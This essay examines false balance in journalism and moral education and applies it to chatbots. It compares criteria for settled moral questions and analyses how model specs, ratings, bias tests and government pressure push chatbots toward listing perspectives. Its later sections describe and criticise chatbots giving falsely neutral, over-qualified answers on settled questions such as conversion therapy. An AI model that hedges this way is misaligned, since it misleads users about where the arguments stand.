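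They cited a declaration from a 1990 conference in Geneva, where more than 700 scientists urged countries to act immediately, and the climate convention that 160 countries signed in 1992. But the convention is an agreement between governments, and the Geneva scientists were making a recommendation as well as reporting a finding.

The science journalist John Fleck objected to the Boykoffs' paper in *The Media and Climate Change*, a post on his blog Inkstain. The IPCC, he wrote, describes what is happening and what would follow from various levels of emissions, but leaves governments to weigh the costs and does not say that they must act immediately. A story that quotes people for and against immediate cuts is therefore covering a political debate. A reader who taught the paper in class accepted this but defended part of the Boykoffs' complaint. In one of their examples, the *Washington Post*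 quoted Bush administration officials on the "numerous uncertainties" about the causes of warming and did not correct them. That claim was about science, so a report could be fairly balanced about the policy and still give false balance to a fact on which the policy depended.

Maxwell Boykoff later made Fleck's distinction himself. In 2008 he criticised the moderator of a Republican debate for asking in a single question whether climate change was a serious threat and whether people had caused it. He wrote that scientists agreed about the cause, but that the seriousness of the threat was a judgment call worth debating. Fleck pointed out on Inkstain that the 2004 paper had also combined the two questions.

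Fleck was right that science can't show by itself what governments ought to do, because that also depends on what people owe to those whom warming would harm. But that doesn't make the moral part doubtful, since hardly anyone would deny that it is wrong to do serious and lasting harm to others for a small benefit to oneself. Someone could still argue that the 287 articles were falsely balanced, but they would need a moral standard and estimates of the size of the harms and benefits. Gelbspan, who wanted equal weight for political and social issues, offered no such standard.

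### Four test questions

Several criteria for a settled moral question are available. They are easier to compare on particular cases:

- Was chattel slavery, the ownership of people as property, wrong?
- Is it wrong to put a child through conversion therapy, meaning treatment intended to stop them being gay?
- Is it wrong to eat meat if one could eat well without it?
- Is it wrong to have an abortion in the first three months of pregnancy?

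Whether a moral question has a clearly better answer can depend on its wording. People also use "conversion therapy" for attempts to change someone's gender identity, and they disagree about which treatments that includes. Abortion late in pregnancy, or after a rape, is a different question with different arguments, so a critic who calls "abortion" settled or open needs to say which question she means.

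### The state of the arguments

Teachers have long had to decide which moral questions to present to children as open. The philosopher of education Michael Hand uses an "epistemic criterion" that he takes from an earlier philosopher, Robert Dearden. As Warnick and Smith summarise it, teachers should treat a matter as controversial when people can hold contrary views on it without being contrary to reason. They should then teach it non-directively, without trying to persuade pupils of an answer. If only one view is reasonable, they may teach it directively, with the aim that pupils believe it.

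Aldridge's *Reading Task* (2026), a guide for students of Hand's work, explains why disagreement alone doesn't make a question controversial. Some people deny that the earth is round, but no one thinks schools should therefore leave its shape open. Hand rejects the rule that any disagreement is sufficient, which he calls the behavioural criterion, because it counts too many questions as controversial.

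Hand (2007), in *Should we teach homosexuality as a controversial issue?*, applied the epistemic criterion to whether homosexual acts are wrong. He considered three arguments that they are wrong and found none rationally defensible. He concluded that teachers should encourage pupils to think that such acts are morally acceptable.

This criterion fits the idea of false balance well because it concerns the support for a view rather than its popularity. But somebody has to judge the arguments. Aldridge refers students who want to dispute Hand's conclusion to a paper by the legal philosopher John Finnis, who defends the opposite conclusion and plainly doesn't think his own argument is contrary to reason. A reader has to do some moral philosophy to decide between Finnis and Hand, and may do it badly.

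Some flaws in an argument are easier to recognise than others, though, even for people who disagree about its conclusion. The argument may rest on a false factual claim. Its supporters may refuse to accept the same reasoning when it is applied to them, or may disregard the interests of the people who would be worse off without giving a reason. Checking for the last two flaws also helps to correct for the sympathy that misled newspapers about lynching and waterboarding, because whoever checks has to look at the case from the side of people unlike themselves.

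Arguments for chattel slavery fail on every count. Defenders of slavery falsely claimed that enslaved people were incapable of freedom and better off in bondage. Abraham Lincoln observed that although many books praised slavery, no one ever wanted to benefit from it by becoming a slave.

This criterion also settles the question of conversion therapy, whether Hand or Finnis is right. In 2009 a task force of the American Psychological Association reviewed the research and concluded that attempts to change sexual orientation are unlikely to work and carry some risk of harm. So even a parent who thinks homosexual acts are wrong lacks a good reason to put a child through the treatment. The strongest reply is that parents have authority over their children's moral upbringing, but that authority doesn't usually extend to risky treatments that are unlikely to work.

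The arguments about meat are much more evenly balanced. Most defenders of eating it accept that animals suffer, and many of them object to cruelty to dogs, so they need to explain why the suffering of pigs counts for less. Some argue that animals lack the kind of self-awareness that would make killing them wrong, or that an animal raised kindly has a life it would otherwise not have had. The second argument does not apply to factory farming, where the animals' lives are bad. Informed people disagree on the narrower question of whether it is wrong to eat meat at all, and neither side is making an obvious mistake.

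Asking whether either side disregards anyone does not settle the question of early abortion, because the dispute is about whether the embryo counts as someone. Opponents of abortion think its defenders ignore a human being, and defenders think opponents ignore the woman whose body and future are at stake. People can agree on every fact about how an embryo develops and still disagree about when it begins to matter morally.

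Hand's critics have mostly disputed what teachers should do with the criterion. *When to teach for belief* (Tillson 2017) reconstructs Hand's argument that teachers who stay neutral on a well-supported view will lead pupils to think that evidence doesn't settle anything. Warnick and Smith reply that pupils given a mathematics problem without its solution understand that the teacher wants them to find it, and don't conclude that it has none. Tillson accepts this reply, which applies equally to the claim that treating two views neutrally implies they are equally well supported.

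Hand also argued that a teacher can persuade pupils of an undecided claim only by irrational means. Tillson disagrees, because evidence can make a belief reasonable without making it unreasonable to reject. He defends the criterion on different grounds for "momentous propositions", those on which a mistaken belief would do great harm. He imagines a heavy smoker who learns from his doctor that he has lung cancer, probably caused by smoking. The man asks why nobody told him, and the doctor replies that the man never asked. Most people would think the doctor and everyone else who knew had done something wrong.

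Warnick and Smith prefer what they call soft-directive teaching, in which a teacher says which position she finds most reasonable, gives her reasons and invites pupils to consider why she might be wrong. Tillson objects that a teacher who does this for every subject gives pupils the same confidence about how the dinosaurs died as about whether they existed. In *The Epistemic Criterion* (2014), the theologian Cooling resists using the criterion as the only test of whether an issue is controversial. Hand surveyed the objections in *Revisited* (2026) and still defends it.

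### Counting opinions

If judging arguments is too hard, a speaker could count how many qualified people accept each answer. The nearest thing to a poll of experts on moral questions is the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which covered 100 questions and drew responses from 1,785 English-speaking philosophers (Bourget and Chalmers, *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*). In commentary quoted in Daily Nous' *What Philosophers Believe*, Bourget and Chalmers note that philosophers already cite the distribution of opinion in their field to justify which views to take seriously.

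*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports that roughly 82 per cent of the philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that an abortion in the first three months, without special circumstances, is permissible, and about 13 per cent took the opposite view. About 48 per cent thought it permissible to eat animals in ordinary circumstances and about 45 per cent did not, although most of the second group would still allow animal products such as milk and eggs. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* lists nothing on slavery or conversion therapy. Philosophers would probably have been nearly unanimous about slavery, so polls of this kind are least useful for identifying the most secure answers.

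Agreement among experts is good evidence only if they didn't all reach their view for the same bad reason. Tillson compares it to checking a sum, where you should become more confident if someone else gets the same total without seeing yours. He concedes that requiring full independence would be too strict, since climate scientists work together. But philosophers' agreement about abortion is less independent than climate scientists' agreement. Most of the philosophers surveyed came from North America, Europe and Australasia, and people in one profession often share a political outlook and attitude to religion. If religious opponents of abortion are less likely to become academic philosophers, the survey would show a large majority against their view even if the arguments were evenly matched.

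The result on meat may have the opposite bias. Many of the philosophers who answered presumably eat meat, which gives them a motive to find it permissible. So when nearly half of the respondents say it is wrong, that is stronger evidence than the same split would be on a question where they had no personal stake.

Public opinion is an even worse guide. Ipsos' *Global views on abortion 2020* (2020) found that 70 per cent of people across 25 countries thought abortion should be permitted, including those who would allow it only in certain circumstances. The share was 88 per cent in Sweden, 48 per cent in Peru and 24 per cent in Malaysia. If national opinion settled moral questions, the same list of views about abortion could be falsely balanced in Sweden and fair in Peru. In the United States in January 2021, 62 per cent wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases and 36 per cent wanted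 it to be illegal in all or most (PRRI, 2026). Both polls are about the law, and some people who think abortion is wrong don't want to forbid it.

Most people in most countries eat meat and see nothing wrong with it, so popular agreement would make the ethics of eating meat a settled question, even though philosophers still disagree about it. By the same test, white opinion in the American South in 1850 would have made the wrongness of slavery an open question at best.

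### Basic rights and reasonable disagreement

Another approach looks at the kind of disagreement involved. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the political philosopher John Rawls argued that people who reason well in a free society can disagree about religion and the good life without anyone being at fault. The evidence is often complex, and people weigh the same considerations differently, partly because their experiences differ. But Rawls reserved the word "reasonable" for people who accept others as free and equal and want to live with them on terms that everyone could accept. A defender of slavery refuses to do this, however sincere he is and however many people agree with him.

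Under Rawls's idea, a moral question is settled when one of the answers denies some people their basic rights, however many people support that answer. This criterion is a better guide to the question of slavery than any poll. It also condemns conversion therapy, since the treatment exposes a child to harm for the sake of someone else's convictions, but it doesn't determine whether those convictions are mistaken.

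That silence is one of Hand's reasons for rejecting a similar rule, which he calls the political criterion. On that rule, a moral question is controversial if the state's commitment to basic rights and liberties supports neither answer. What people eat is a private matter by this standard, and the state should not force anyone to eat well, but teachers still encourage children to eat healthily. Hand uses this to argue that limits on coercion are not limits on persuasion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*, everyone agrees that an act's immorality is not enough to justify state coercion, but a speaker who gives a verdict coerces nobody.

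Some liberals would have public schools teach only what politically reasonable citizens could accept. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, argues that this view either has absurd consequences or avoids them only by undermining itself.

The criterion of basic rights works poorly for meat and abortion. Rawls's theory of justice covers only citizens, and animals aren't citizens, so under this criterion they have no rights for meat-eaters to violate. That follows from the theory's scope, not from any argument that animals don't matter. The criterion can't settle the abortion question because people disagree about whether the embryo has rights. Rawls suggested in a footnote that any reasonable weighing of political values would give women a right to early abortion, but he later wrote that the footnote expressed his opinion, not an argument.

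| Criterion | Slavery | Conversion therapy for a child | Eating meat | Early abortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the arguments | Settled: wrong | Settled: wrong | Open | Open |
| Agreement among philosophers | Not in the survey, almost certainly settled | Not in the survey | Open | Large majority: permissible |
| Agreement among the public | Settled now, but not in the South of 1850 | Varies by country | Settled: permissible | Varies by country |
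| Basic rights | Settled: wrong | Settled: wrong | No answer | Depends on the embryo's status |

The state of the arguments best explains what makes a moral question settled, and the other criteria are useful as evidence about the arguments. If nearly all moral philosophers accept an answer, that is a reason to suspect the arguments against it are weak. An answer that denies somebody basic rights is usually reached by disregarding that person's interests. When these signs conflict, as they do on abortion, a speaker has to return to the arguments.

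### If there are no moral facts

Some people think that moral claims can't be true or false, or are true only relative to a person or culture. They may conclude that no moral view has more support than another, so giving two of them equal weight can't be false balance. The NeuroLogica Blog gave much the same reason for balancing political coverage.

Most versions of the view that there are no moral facts still allow some answers to moral questions to be clearly better than others. The case for slavery depended on false statements about enslaved people, and those statements would be false even if there were no moral facts. A person who regards moral views as attitudes can still think that some attitudes survive better information and consistent application while others do not. That person can be completely convinced that slavery is wrong, and can think that a list presenting its defenders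 as near equals of its opponents misleads readers about the defenders' reasons.

The strictest version, error theory, holds that every claim that something is right or wrong is untrue. An error theorist has to reject the claim that slavery was wrong, but she also has to reject the claim that a speaker ought to remain neutral on moral questions. She therefore can't consistently use her theory as a moral argument for listing views.

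Philosophers also disagree about whether there are moral facts. In Bourget and Chalmers' survey, about 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that moral facts exist, and about 26 per cent towards anti-realism. A cautious speaker can reasonably keep this doubt in mind, but it applies equally to all four test questions, so it can't be a reason to give a verdict on one and a list of views on another.

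### Settled answers that were wrong

A more serious objection is that people have often been sure about moral questions and wrong. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, and a textbook writer in the 1950s could have written that respectable people agreed it was wrong. Anyone who presents a moral question as settled today might be making the same kind of mistake.

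The examples are mostly cases in which widespread agreement was wrong. In the case of homosexuality, as in the lynching reports, the people who agreed had seldom listened to those they were judging, and much of what they believed about them was false. A critic at the time could have found this out, as Ida B. Wells did about lynching. These cases give reason to distrust agreement that excludes the people most affected, and to check its factual basis. They are weaker evidence against answers that have survived such a check.

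Treating every moral question as open also leads to mistakes. A writer who presented slavery as an open question in 1850 was wrong, and helped slavery's defenders, who needed the question to stay open.

Carrie Figdor, a philosopher and former journalist whom Kind quotes in the AskPhilosophers exchange, says that balance depends on what people know at the time. She would give no voice to Holocaust deniers in a report on genocide, because the facts make their view irrelevant, but she notes that news is always open to revision. A moral question can likewise have a clearly better answer that is still open to revision. Tillson thinks teachers should teach the best-supported claims while admitting that even these are fallible.

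Caution remains justified because people can misapply a criterion. Sowey and Lockrobin, who teach philosophy to children and partly agree with Hand, point out that teachers will probably sometimes mistake a controversial moral standard for an uncontroversial one, and so risk indoctrinating their pupils even though they meant to follow the criterion.

### Acting under doubt

A speaker who can't be certain that a moral question is settled must still choose a reply. How sure the speaker should be before giving a verdict depends on how much harm it would do to treat an open question as settled, compared with treating a settled question as open.

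Let p be the probability that one answer to the question is clearly better, and assume for now that the speaker knows which answer that would be. Let a be the cost of presenting a settled question as open, and b the cost of presenting an open question as settled. A listing answer is a mistake only if the question is settled, so its expected cost is p × a. A verdict is a mistake only if the question is open, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × b. The verdict is the better choice when

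p × a > (1 − p) × b

and rearranging gives

p > b ÷ (a + b)

A speaker can err by giving a verdict on an open question or by treating a settled question as open. If these mistakes are equally bad, the speaker should give a verdict whenever the question is more likely settled than not. If the first is four times as bad as the second, the speaker should give a verdict only when the probability that the question is settled is above 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8.

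| Cost of closing an open question (b) | Probability needed for a verdict |
|---|---|
| Half of a | 0.33 |
| Equal to a | 0.50 |
| Twice a | 0.67 |
| Four times a | 0.80 |
| Nine times a | 0.90 |

There is reason to think b is usually larger than a. People who read a list can still weigh the views for themselves, while a verdict may stop them thinking about a question that deserves thought. Giving a verdict also dismisses people who have good reasons for the other view, and they may stop trusting the speaker on other subjects. The figure of four is only an illustration, though, and no one has measured either harm.

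Tillson's momentous propositions are cases in which a is large. A parent deciding whether to send a gay son for conversion therapy will act on the reply, and the boy will bear the consequences if a list makes the treatment look like one reasonable option among others. The same list would do much less harm to a student writing an essay on the history of psychiatry. The bar can therefore be lower for one person than for another who asks the same question. If a speaker is 95 per cent sure that the question is settled, the list is the better reply only if b is more than 19 times as large as a.

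Here p is the probability that one answer is clearly better, which is different from both the share of people who favour that answer and the probability that it is correct. The survey finding that 82 per cent of philosophers think early abortion is permissible therefore does not by itself show that p meets the bar of 0.8 and that a verdict is justified. A speaker could be 80 per cent confident that early abortion is permissible and only 20 per cent confident that one answer is clearly better. If the 13 per cent who disagree have careful arguments, those arguments lower p.

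The rule also assumes that the speaker would back the right side of a settled question. Dropping that assumption is a way to take the objection from history seriously. Suppose there is a probability q that the speaker backs the worse answer to a settled question, at a cost c. The expected cost of a verdict increases by p × q × c, and the bar becomes

p > b ÷ (a + b − q × c)

Suppose b is four times a, and c is ten times a because endorsing the wrong side of a settled question is much worse than listing both. If the speaker picks the wrong side once in a hundred cases, the bar rises only from 0.80 to about 0.82. At an error rate of one in twenty it is 0.89, and at one in ten it reaches 1, so the speaker should never give a verdict. Someone who thinks today's confident moral judgments are wrong that often has a sound argument for listing views, but has to explain why the rate would be close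 to one in ten for slavery.

Where the bar falls depends on whose costs the speaker counts. A company that answers moral questions for the public will hear from customers who resent a verdict, and is much less likely to hear from the boy whose parents read a list. If it estimated a and b from its complaints, it would set the bar for giving a verdict too high on the questions where a list does the most harm.

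## Why chatbots answer moral questions with lists of perspectives

A company can influence how its chatbot answers moral questions when it chooses the text the model learns from, collects people's ratings of the model's answers, writes rules for how the model should behave, and tests the result. Any of these steps could push the chatbot towards listing perspectives. Companies have published many of their rules and some of their tests, but outsiders have to infer most of what happens in training.

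### From training text to a finished answer

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Some of that text lists views on purpose, as Wikipedia does under its "neutral point of view" policy. Jonathan Stray of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley, takes this policy as a model for chatbots. His paper *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) explains that Wikipedia's editors try to write articles that all the major participants in a dispute would accept as accurate about their own views. But the training text also contains many blunt moral opinions from columns and forums. It therefore explains how a chatbot is able to write a list of perspectives, but not why it would tend to write one instead of giving a blunt opinion.

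Next, people compare the chatbot's answers and choose the ones they prefer. The company uses these choices to train a second model to predict people's preferences, then trains the chatbot to write answers that the second model scores highly. If the raters prefer even-handed answers to moral questions, the chatbot learns to give them. This training method is well documented, but its effect on moral answers is an inference.

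OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes its rules for its models as the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call it a "north star" for OpenAI's systems and present tests that measure how well models follow it. But when OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026, it acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

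Independent researchers have found some connection between companies' published rules and their chatbots' answers. *SpecEval* (2025) turned the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 2,360 test prompts, put them to 16 models, and had language models judge the replies. OpenAI's models did comparatively well on presenting varied political opinions and less well on avoiding political manipulation. The rule about varied opinions may have shaped the models' training, but raters who liked balanced answers could also have produced the first result.

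Public preferences can affect a chatbot through its rules as well as through ratings. OpenAI showed members of the public four possible replies to each of a set of prompts where the ideal answer may be a matter of opinion, and asked them to rank the replies and explain their choices. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that the company then clarified several parts of the Spec, including the section on objectivity, partly in response to such input.

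### The written rules

The preference for balance goes back to the first edition of OpenAI's Model Spec in May 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviours. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, describes a section called "Seek the truth together", under which models should help users make their own decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda.

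In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) wrote that on factual questions, such as whether the earth is flat, the model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally give relevant context, including laws, social norms and cultural perspectives, "without taking a stance".

Two clauses make exceptions for settled matters. On fundamental human rights violations such as genocide and slavery, the model should "clearly state these are wrong". More generally, in scenarios with "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective", it should answer plainly "without resorting to false neutrality or excessive qualifications". Even then, OpenAI does not want it to offer "blanket condemnation" or try to persuade the user.

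On paper, OpenAI's rules do not require false balance. They call for the right kind of answer to three of the four test questions in the last section: a verdict on slavery, and a description of the dispute on eating meat and early abortion. The rules are much less clear about whether it is wrong to put a child through conversion therapy. A model could class this as a human rights violation, as a case with no valid opposing view, or as an ordinary moral question on which it should stay neutral.

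OpenAI's examples don't help much with cases like this. OpenAI illustrated the clause about false neutrality with the question of whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about the examples OpenAI added a year later. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he wrote that many of them had "overdetermined answers" and taught a model little about difficult cases. Easy examples show a model how to answer questions about slavery and tall athletes, but they give it no guidance on the cases in between.

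Another OpenAI rule is that a model should give attention to different views in proportion to their "level of acceptance and evidential support". This resembles the BBC's standard of due weight, and it rules out automatic equal time. Acceptance and evidence usually agree for scientific claims. For a moral claim, acceptance is much easier to measure than the strength of the arguments, so a model may weight views by their popularity instead.

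OpenAI also counts "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as a possible way of steering people, but it does not give a similar warning about including a view. If Neil Levy is right that a source's decision to include a view is evidence that the view is credible, then including a view influences people too. A developer that worries only about omission will tend to build chatbots whose lists are too long.

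Some of the Spec's model answers would encourage users to infer that opposing views have equal merit. A chatbot asked whether it believes in affirmative action may answer that it has no opinions but can present varying perspectives. If told to pick a side in an unnamed debate, it may pretend to flip a coin and answer "yes". The coin flip is obviously a joke, but people flip coins when they have no reason to prefer either option.

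The edition of 29 October 2026 reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It kept objectivity among the firmer defaults, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one on a guess about what the user would like to hear. Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old and found them philosophically and practically similar.

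Anthropic published a new constitution for its chatbot Claude in January 2026. The constitution compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on all sides of deep moral and political divisions. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. But the constitution adds that this reticence does not license "false balance". The reticence applies mainly where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, and the constitution gives the ethics of abortion as an example. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so, even if some people won't like it.

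Anthropic's guidance is closer than OpenAI's default to the criterion that Michael Hand proposed for schools, because it asks why people disagree about the particular question. But its example of a clear matter is the shape of the earth, which leaves more doubt about how Claude should answer clear moral questions. Anthropic also lets Claude decline to share a view while acknowledging that it has one, which should weaken implied parity. Like the judge's dinner guests, a user who hears that the chatbot is withholding its view has no reason to take its silence as a sign that the arguments are even.

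When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and that it wanted Llama to understand and articulate "both sides of a contentious issue". The statement included no exception for settled questions. An issue can be contentious just because people disagree about it, and in that case even a weak position counts as a side.

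| Company | Default on contested questions | Exemption for settled matters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025 edition) | Context without a stance on moral questions | Human rights violations, and cases with no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view |
| Anthropic (2026) | Balanced information, with its own opinions usually held back | Reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree over values or unclear evidence |
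| Meta (2025) | Articulate both sides of a contentious issue | None |

### Tests of political bias

Companies also measure balance, and the scores may influence a model more than written principles do. In October 2025, OpenAI published a test of political bias that used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from neutral to strongly liberal or conservative. A language model then checked the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, inflaming it, presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering only one of several legitimate perspectives, and refusing to answer without good reason.

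If the question about conversion therapy were added to this test, an answer that listed perspectives would commit none of the five faults and get full marks. The score of an answer that gave a verdict would depend on whether the grader thought the question was open. The answer might lose points for expressing a political opinion if the grader considered the question political, and for one-sided coverage unless the grader decided that the other perspective was not legitimate.

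Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, compares a model's answers to 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. A model might have to argue for a policy in one conversation and against it in another, and a grader checks whether it put the same care into both. The grader also notes whether the model acknowledges opposing views and whether it refuses. Anthropic's own models scored 94 and 95 per cent for even-handedness, while Llama 4 scored 66.

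Comparing a chatbot's answers to opposing requests is a good test of whether it helps one party more than another, but it would give odd results on a settled moral question. A model that wrote a full essay on why slavery was wrong, and a short, heavily qualified one on why it was justified, would score badly for even-handedness. Anthropic can avoid the problem by testing only contested topics, but then the score doesn't measure how the model treats settled ones.

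Neither company designed its test for moral questions in general, and if a model scored poorly for political bias on slavery, both would probably change the test rather than the model. The risk is that a chatbot taught to avoid taking sides on 100 or 150 political topics will also avoid taking sides on moral questions that resemble them.

### Maximum equal approval

Stray proposed a different measure, called maximum equal approval. He would show an answer to people on each side of a dispute and ask whether it fairly includes their perspective. The best answer is the one that gets the highest approval rate from all sides equally. He illustrated the idea with three answers from a small Llama model to the question of whether the war in Gaza was a genocide. One leaned towards no, one leaned towards yes, and one set out arguments for both. He judged that the third was probably the right default,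 though only a survey could confirm it. He thought even the best answer might win approval from only 20 per cent of people on each side.

Stray bases the equal treatment of both sides' arguments on the "equal dignity of the people who hold them", without assuming that the arguments are equally good. He also rejects the idea that a chatbot should never change anyone's mind, because a model trained to have no effect on people's opinions would have to hide good arguments. If one side's case is better, he wants readers to see both cases at their best and be persuaded by the better one.

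Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define the measure formally in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the approval that a reply gets from two opposed groups. The researchers first discard any reply if another gets more approval from one group and no less from the other. From the remaining replies, which economists call the Pareto frontier, they choose the one with the smallest gap in approval, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|. Without the first step, the method could choose a reply that both groups hate equally.

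Invented numbers show what this does to a settled question. Suppose that a chatbot could answer the question about conversion therapy in four ways.

| Reply | Approval among opponents of the therapy | Approval among supporters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict that it is wrong | 85% | 10% | 75 points |
| Verdict that it is acceptable | 10% | 85% | 75 points |
| Both views at equal length | 70% | 68% | 2 points |
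| Refusal to answer | 20% | 20% | 0 points |

Both groups approve of the list more than the refusal, so the refusal is eliminated. The list wins because it has the smallest gap of the three remaining replies. It would still win if only one person in twenty supported the therapy, because the measure gives each group equal weight whatever its size. With that split, a simple average of everyone's approval would favour the verdict that the therapy is wrong, by about 81 per cent to 70. Stray and colleagues note that their method also allows for other kinds of balance, such as approval in proportion to the size of each group.

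The history of slavery shows an advantage of giving opposing views equal weight. A chatbot that followed average approval among white Southerners in 1850 would have defended slavery, while one that followed maximum equal approval would at least have given the case against it. But no one could have used that measure to show that the case against slavery was better.

Whether a question gets a list therefore depends on which positions count as sides. Stray says that only significant positions deserve representation, meaning those that many people hold or perhaps those that matter to many people. If there is no debate, he writes, there is a reasonable consensus answer. By that standard, a question is settled once people stop arguing about it, which is close to the behavioural criterion that Hand rejected. Stray is undecided even about the flat earth. He thinks constant hedging about it would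 be tiresome, but says "perhaps" to presenting the best arguments on each side.

Stray and colleagues tested the measure on 7,434 people. They chose 20 issues on which American opinion is most divided, including abortion, gun control and immigration. For each issue, they found ten posts on the discussion site Reddit, ranging from strongly for to strongly against. They collected eight replies to each post, 1,600 in total, from versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. Some were the models' ordinary replies, some argued for one side, and some gave each side a short paragraph. Participants stated their own positions and rated four replies each.

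The balanced reply scored best on the researchers' measure more often than any other kind. On average, the two sides' approval of it differed by less than five percentage points. People's approval of it was also less than ten points below their approval of a reply that argued for their own side. On average, the ordinary replies of every model except Grok got more approval from liberals than from conservatives.

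These results strongly support listing perspectives on open questions. People who disagree about abortion can agree that an answer is fair, and most of them can trust a chatbot that doesn't take their side. The study provides little evidence about settled questions, though, because the researchers deliberately chose disputes over values. They would include a question about whether to tax carbon, for example, but not one about whether the climate is changing. None of the replies they commissioned set out both views and then identified the one with better reasons. The ratings also measured approval of an answer, not whether it left people thinking that the two views were equally reasonable.

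### What ratings would teach a chatbot

The study also helps to explain what happens when people's ratings shape a chatbot. Suppose that raters approve of a one-sided reply by *d* points more than a balanced one if they agree with it, and by *e* points less if they disagree. Let *s* be the share of raters who agree. On average, the one-sided reply gets a higher rating than the balanced one when

*s* × *d* > (1 − *s*) × *e*

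which is the same as

*s* > *e* ÷ (*d* + *e*)

Stray and colleagues found that *d* is at most about ten points. If *e* is 30, which is only a guess, the one-sided reply wins when more than three quarters of raters agree with it, and the list wins otherwise.

So if raters behaved like the people in this study, training a chatbot on their ratings alone would lead it to give verdicts where raters mostly agree and lists of views where they don't, regardless of how strong the arguments are. It would condemn slavery, but it would list views on conversion therapy if enough raters defended the treatment. It might also say that there is nothing wrong with eating meat, because most raters eat it, although philosophers are almost evenly split.

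### Pressure from the US government

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that told federal agencies to buy only language models that follow the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The neutrality principle bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The order also called for contract terms that make a company pay for removing its system if an agency cancels the contract because the company broke the rules.

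The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing, followed with guidance in December 2025 that gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procurement policies to comply. The order governs what the government buys and does not directly regulate the chatbots that companies offer to the public. Still, a company may find it easier to train one model that satisfies both the government and the public.

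Stray and colleagues write that AI companies reacted to the order by tuning their models against tests of neutrality. The dates only partly support this. OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests after the order, so it may have encouraged them. But OpenAI asked its models in May 2024 to take an objective point of view, and Meta released Llama 4 three months before the order, so the order can't be why chatbots began to list views.

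The order could still make companies more cautious about particular questions. No American party defends slavery, so a chatbot can condemn it without seeming partisan. Conversion therapy divides American politicians. An official who dislikes a chatbot's plain verdict on it could see that verdict as ideological, so a list of perspectives is much less risky for the company.

### A rule set off by the subject

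Ratings, tests and purchasing rules all encourage chatbots to list perspectives when a subject is politically sensitive. The most likely explanation for misplaced lists is that a chatbot learns to respond to the subject of a question instead of considering whether the question itself is open. The subject is easy to recognise from a few words, such as "abortion" or "gay". But to find out whether a question is open, a model has to examine the arguments, and whoever trains it has to decide which arguments are good.

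A rule that calls for a list of perspectives on sensitive subjects gives the right result on many questions by accident. Abortion is a sensitive subject, and whether early abortion is wrong is also an open question, so a list is appropriate. But the same rule produces a list about putting a child through conversion therapy, where the arguments on one side are much weaker. It can also fail to produce a list where one is needed. Whether a daughter may read her dead mother's diary is a hard question, but no party campaigns on it, so a chatbot may answer with an unhesitating verdict.

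OpenAI seems to have noticed the problem. One of its 2025 examples asks whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war. According to OpenAI, the right reply is "yes", and the wrong ones include a reply that calls the question complex and says there is no easy answer. A rule based on subjects gets this kind of case wrong, because the question is easy even though its subject is sensitive. But one absurd example won't necessarily teach a model to make the same distinction about a real decision.

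The topic explanation remains an inference. Nobody outside the companies can see which feature of a question leads a model to write a list, and the written rules of OpenAI and Anthropic do mention whether a question is open. But audits of chatbots' answers can test the explanation. If it is right, whether a chatbot gives a list should depend more on how sensitive the subject is than on the state of the arguments.

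Newsrooms made a similar mistake. Reporters who could not check a claim quoted an opponent instead. A list of perspectives serves the same purpose for a company that cannot check its chatbot's moral judgment in millions of conversations.

The excuse for quoting both sides is weaker for a chatbot than for a reporter, because a chatbot can usually summarise the arguments and evidence about conversion therapy in seconds. If it can explain why one side's case fails, it doesn't need to quote both sides instead.

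Gelbspan's reason for balance, that it checks the speaker's own opinions, is stronger for chatbots, since a single model may talk to far more people than any reporter reaches. Stray cites an experiment in early 2024 in which people discussed politics with several language models that were instructed to share their own thoughts but not to persuade. Afterwards, participants' support for Joe Biden had risen by up to two percentage points. OpenAI gives a similar reason for neutrality, writing that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it".

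A chatbot's wide influence is a good reason for it to hold back on open questions, and some people will think this extends to settled ones. But that influence has nothing to do with the merits of the views the chatbot lists. Users can't tell whether it lists several views because of its influence or because of their merits unless it says so. A company that wants its model to stay neutral because of its reach could have the model explain this instead of answering that the question is complex.

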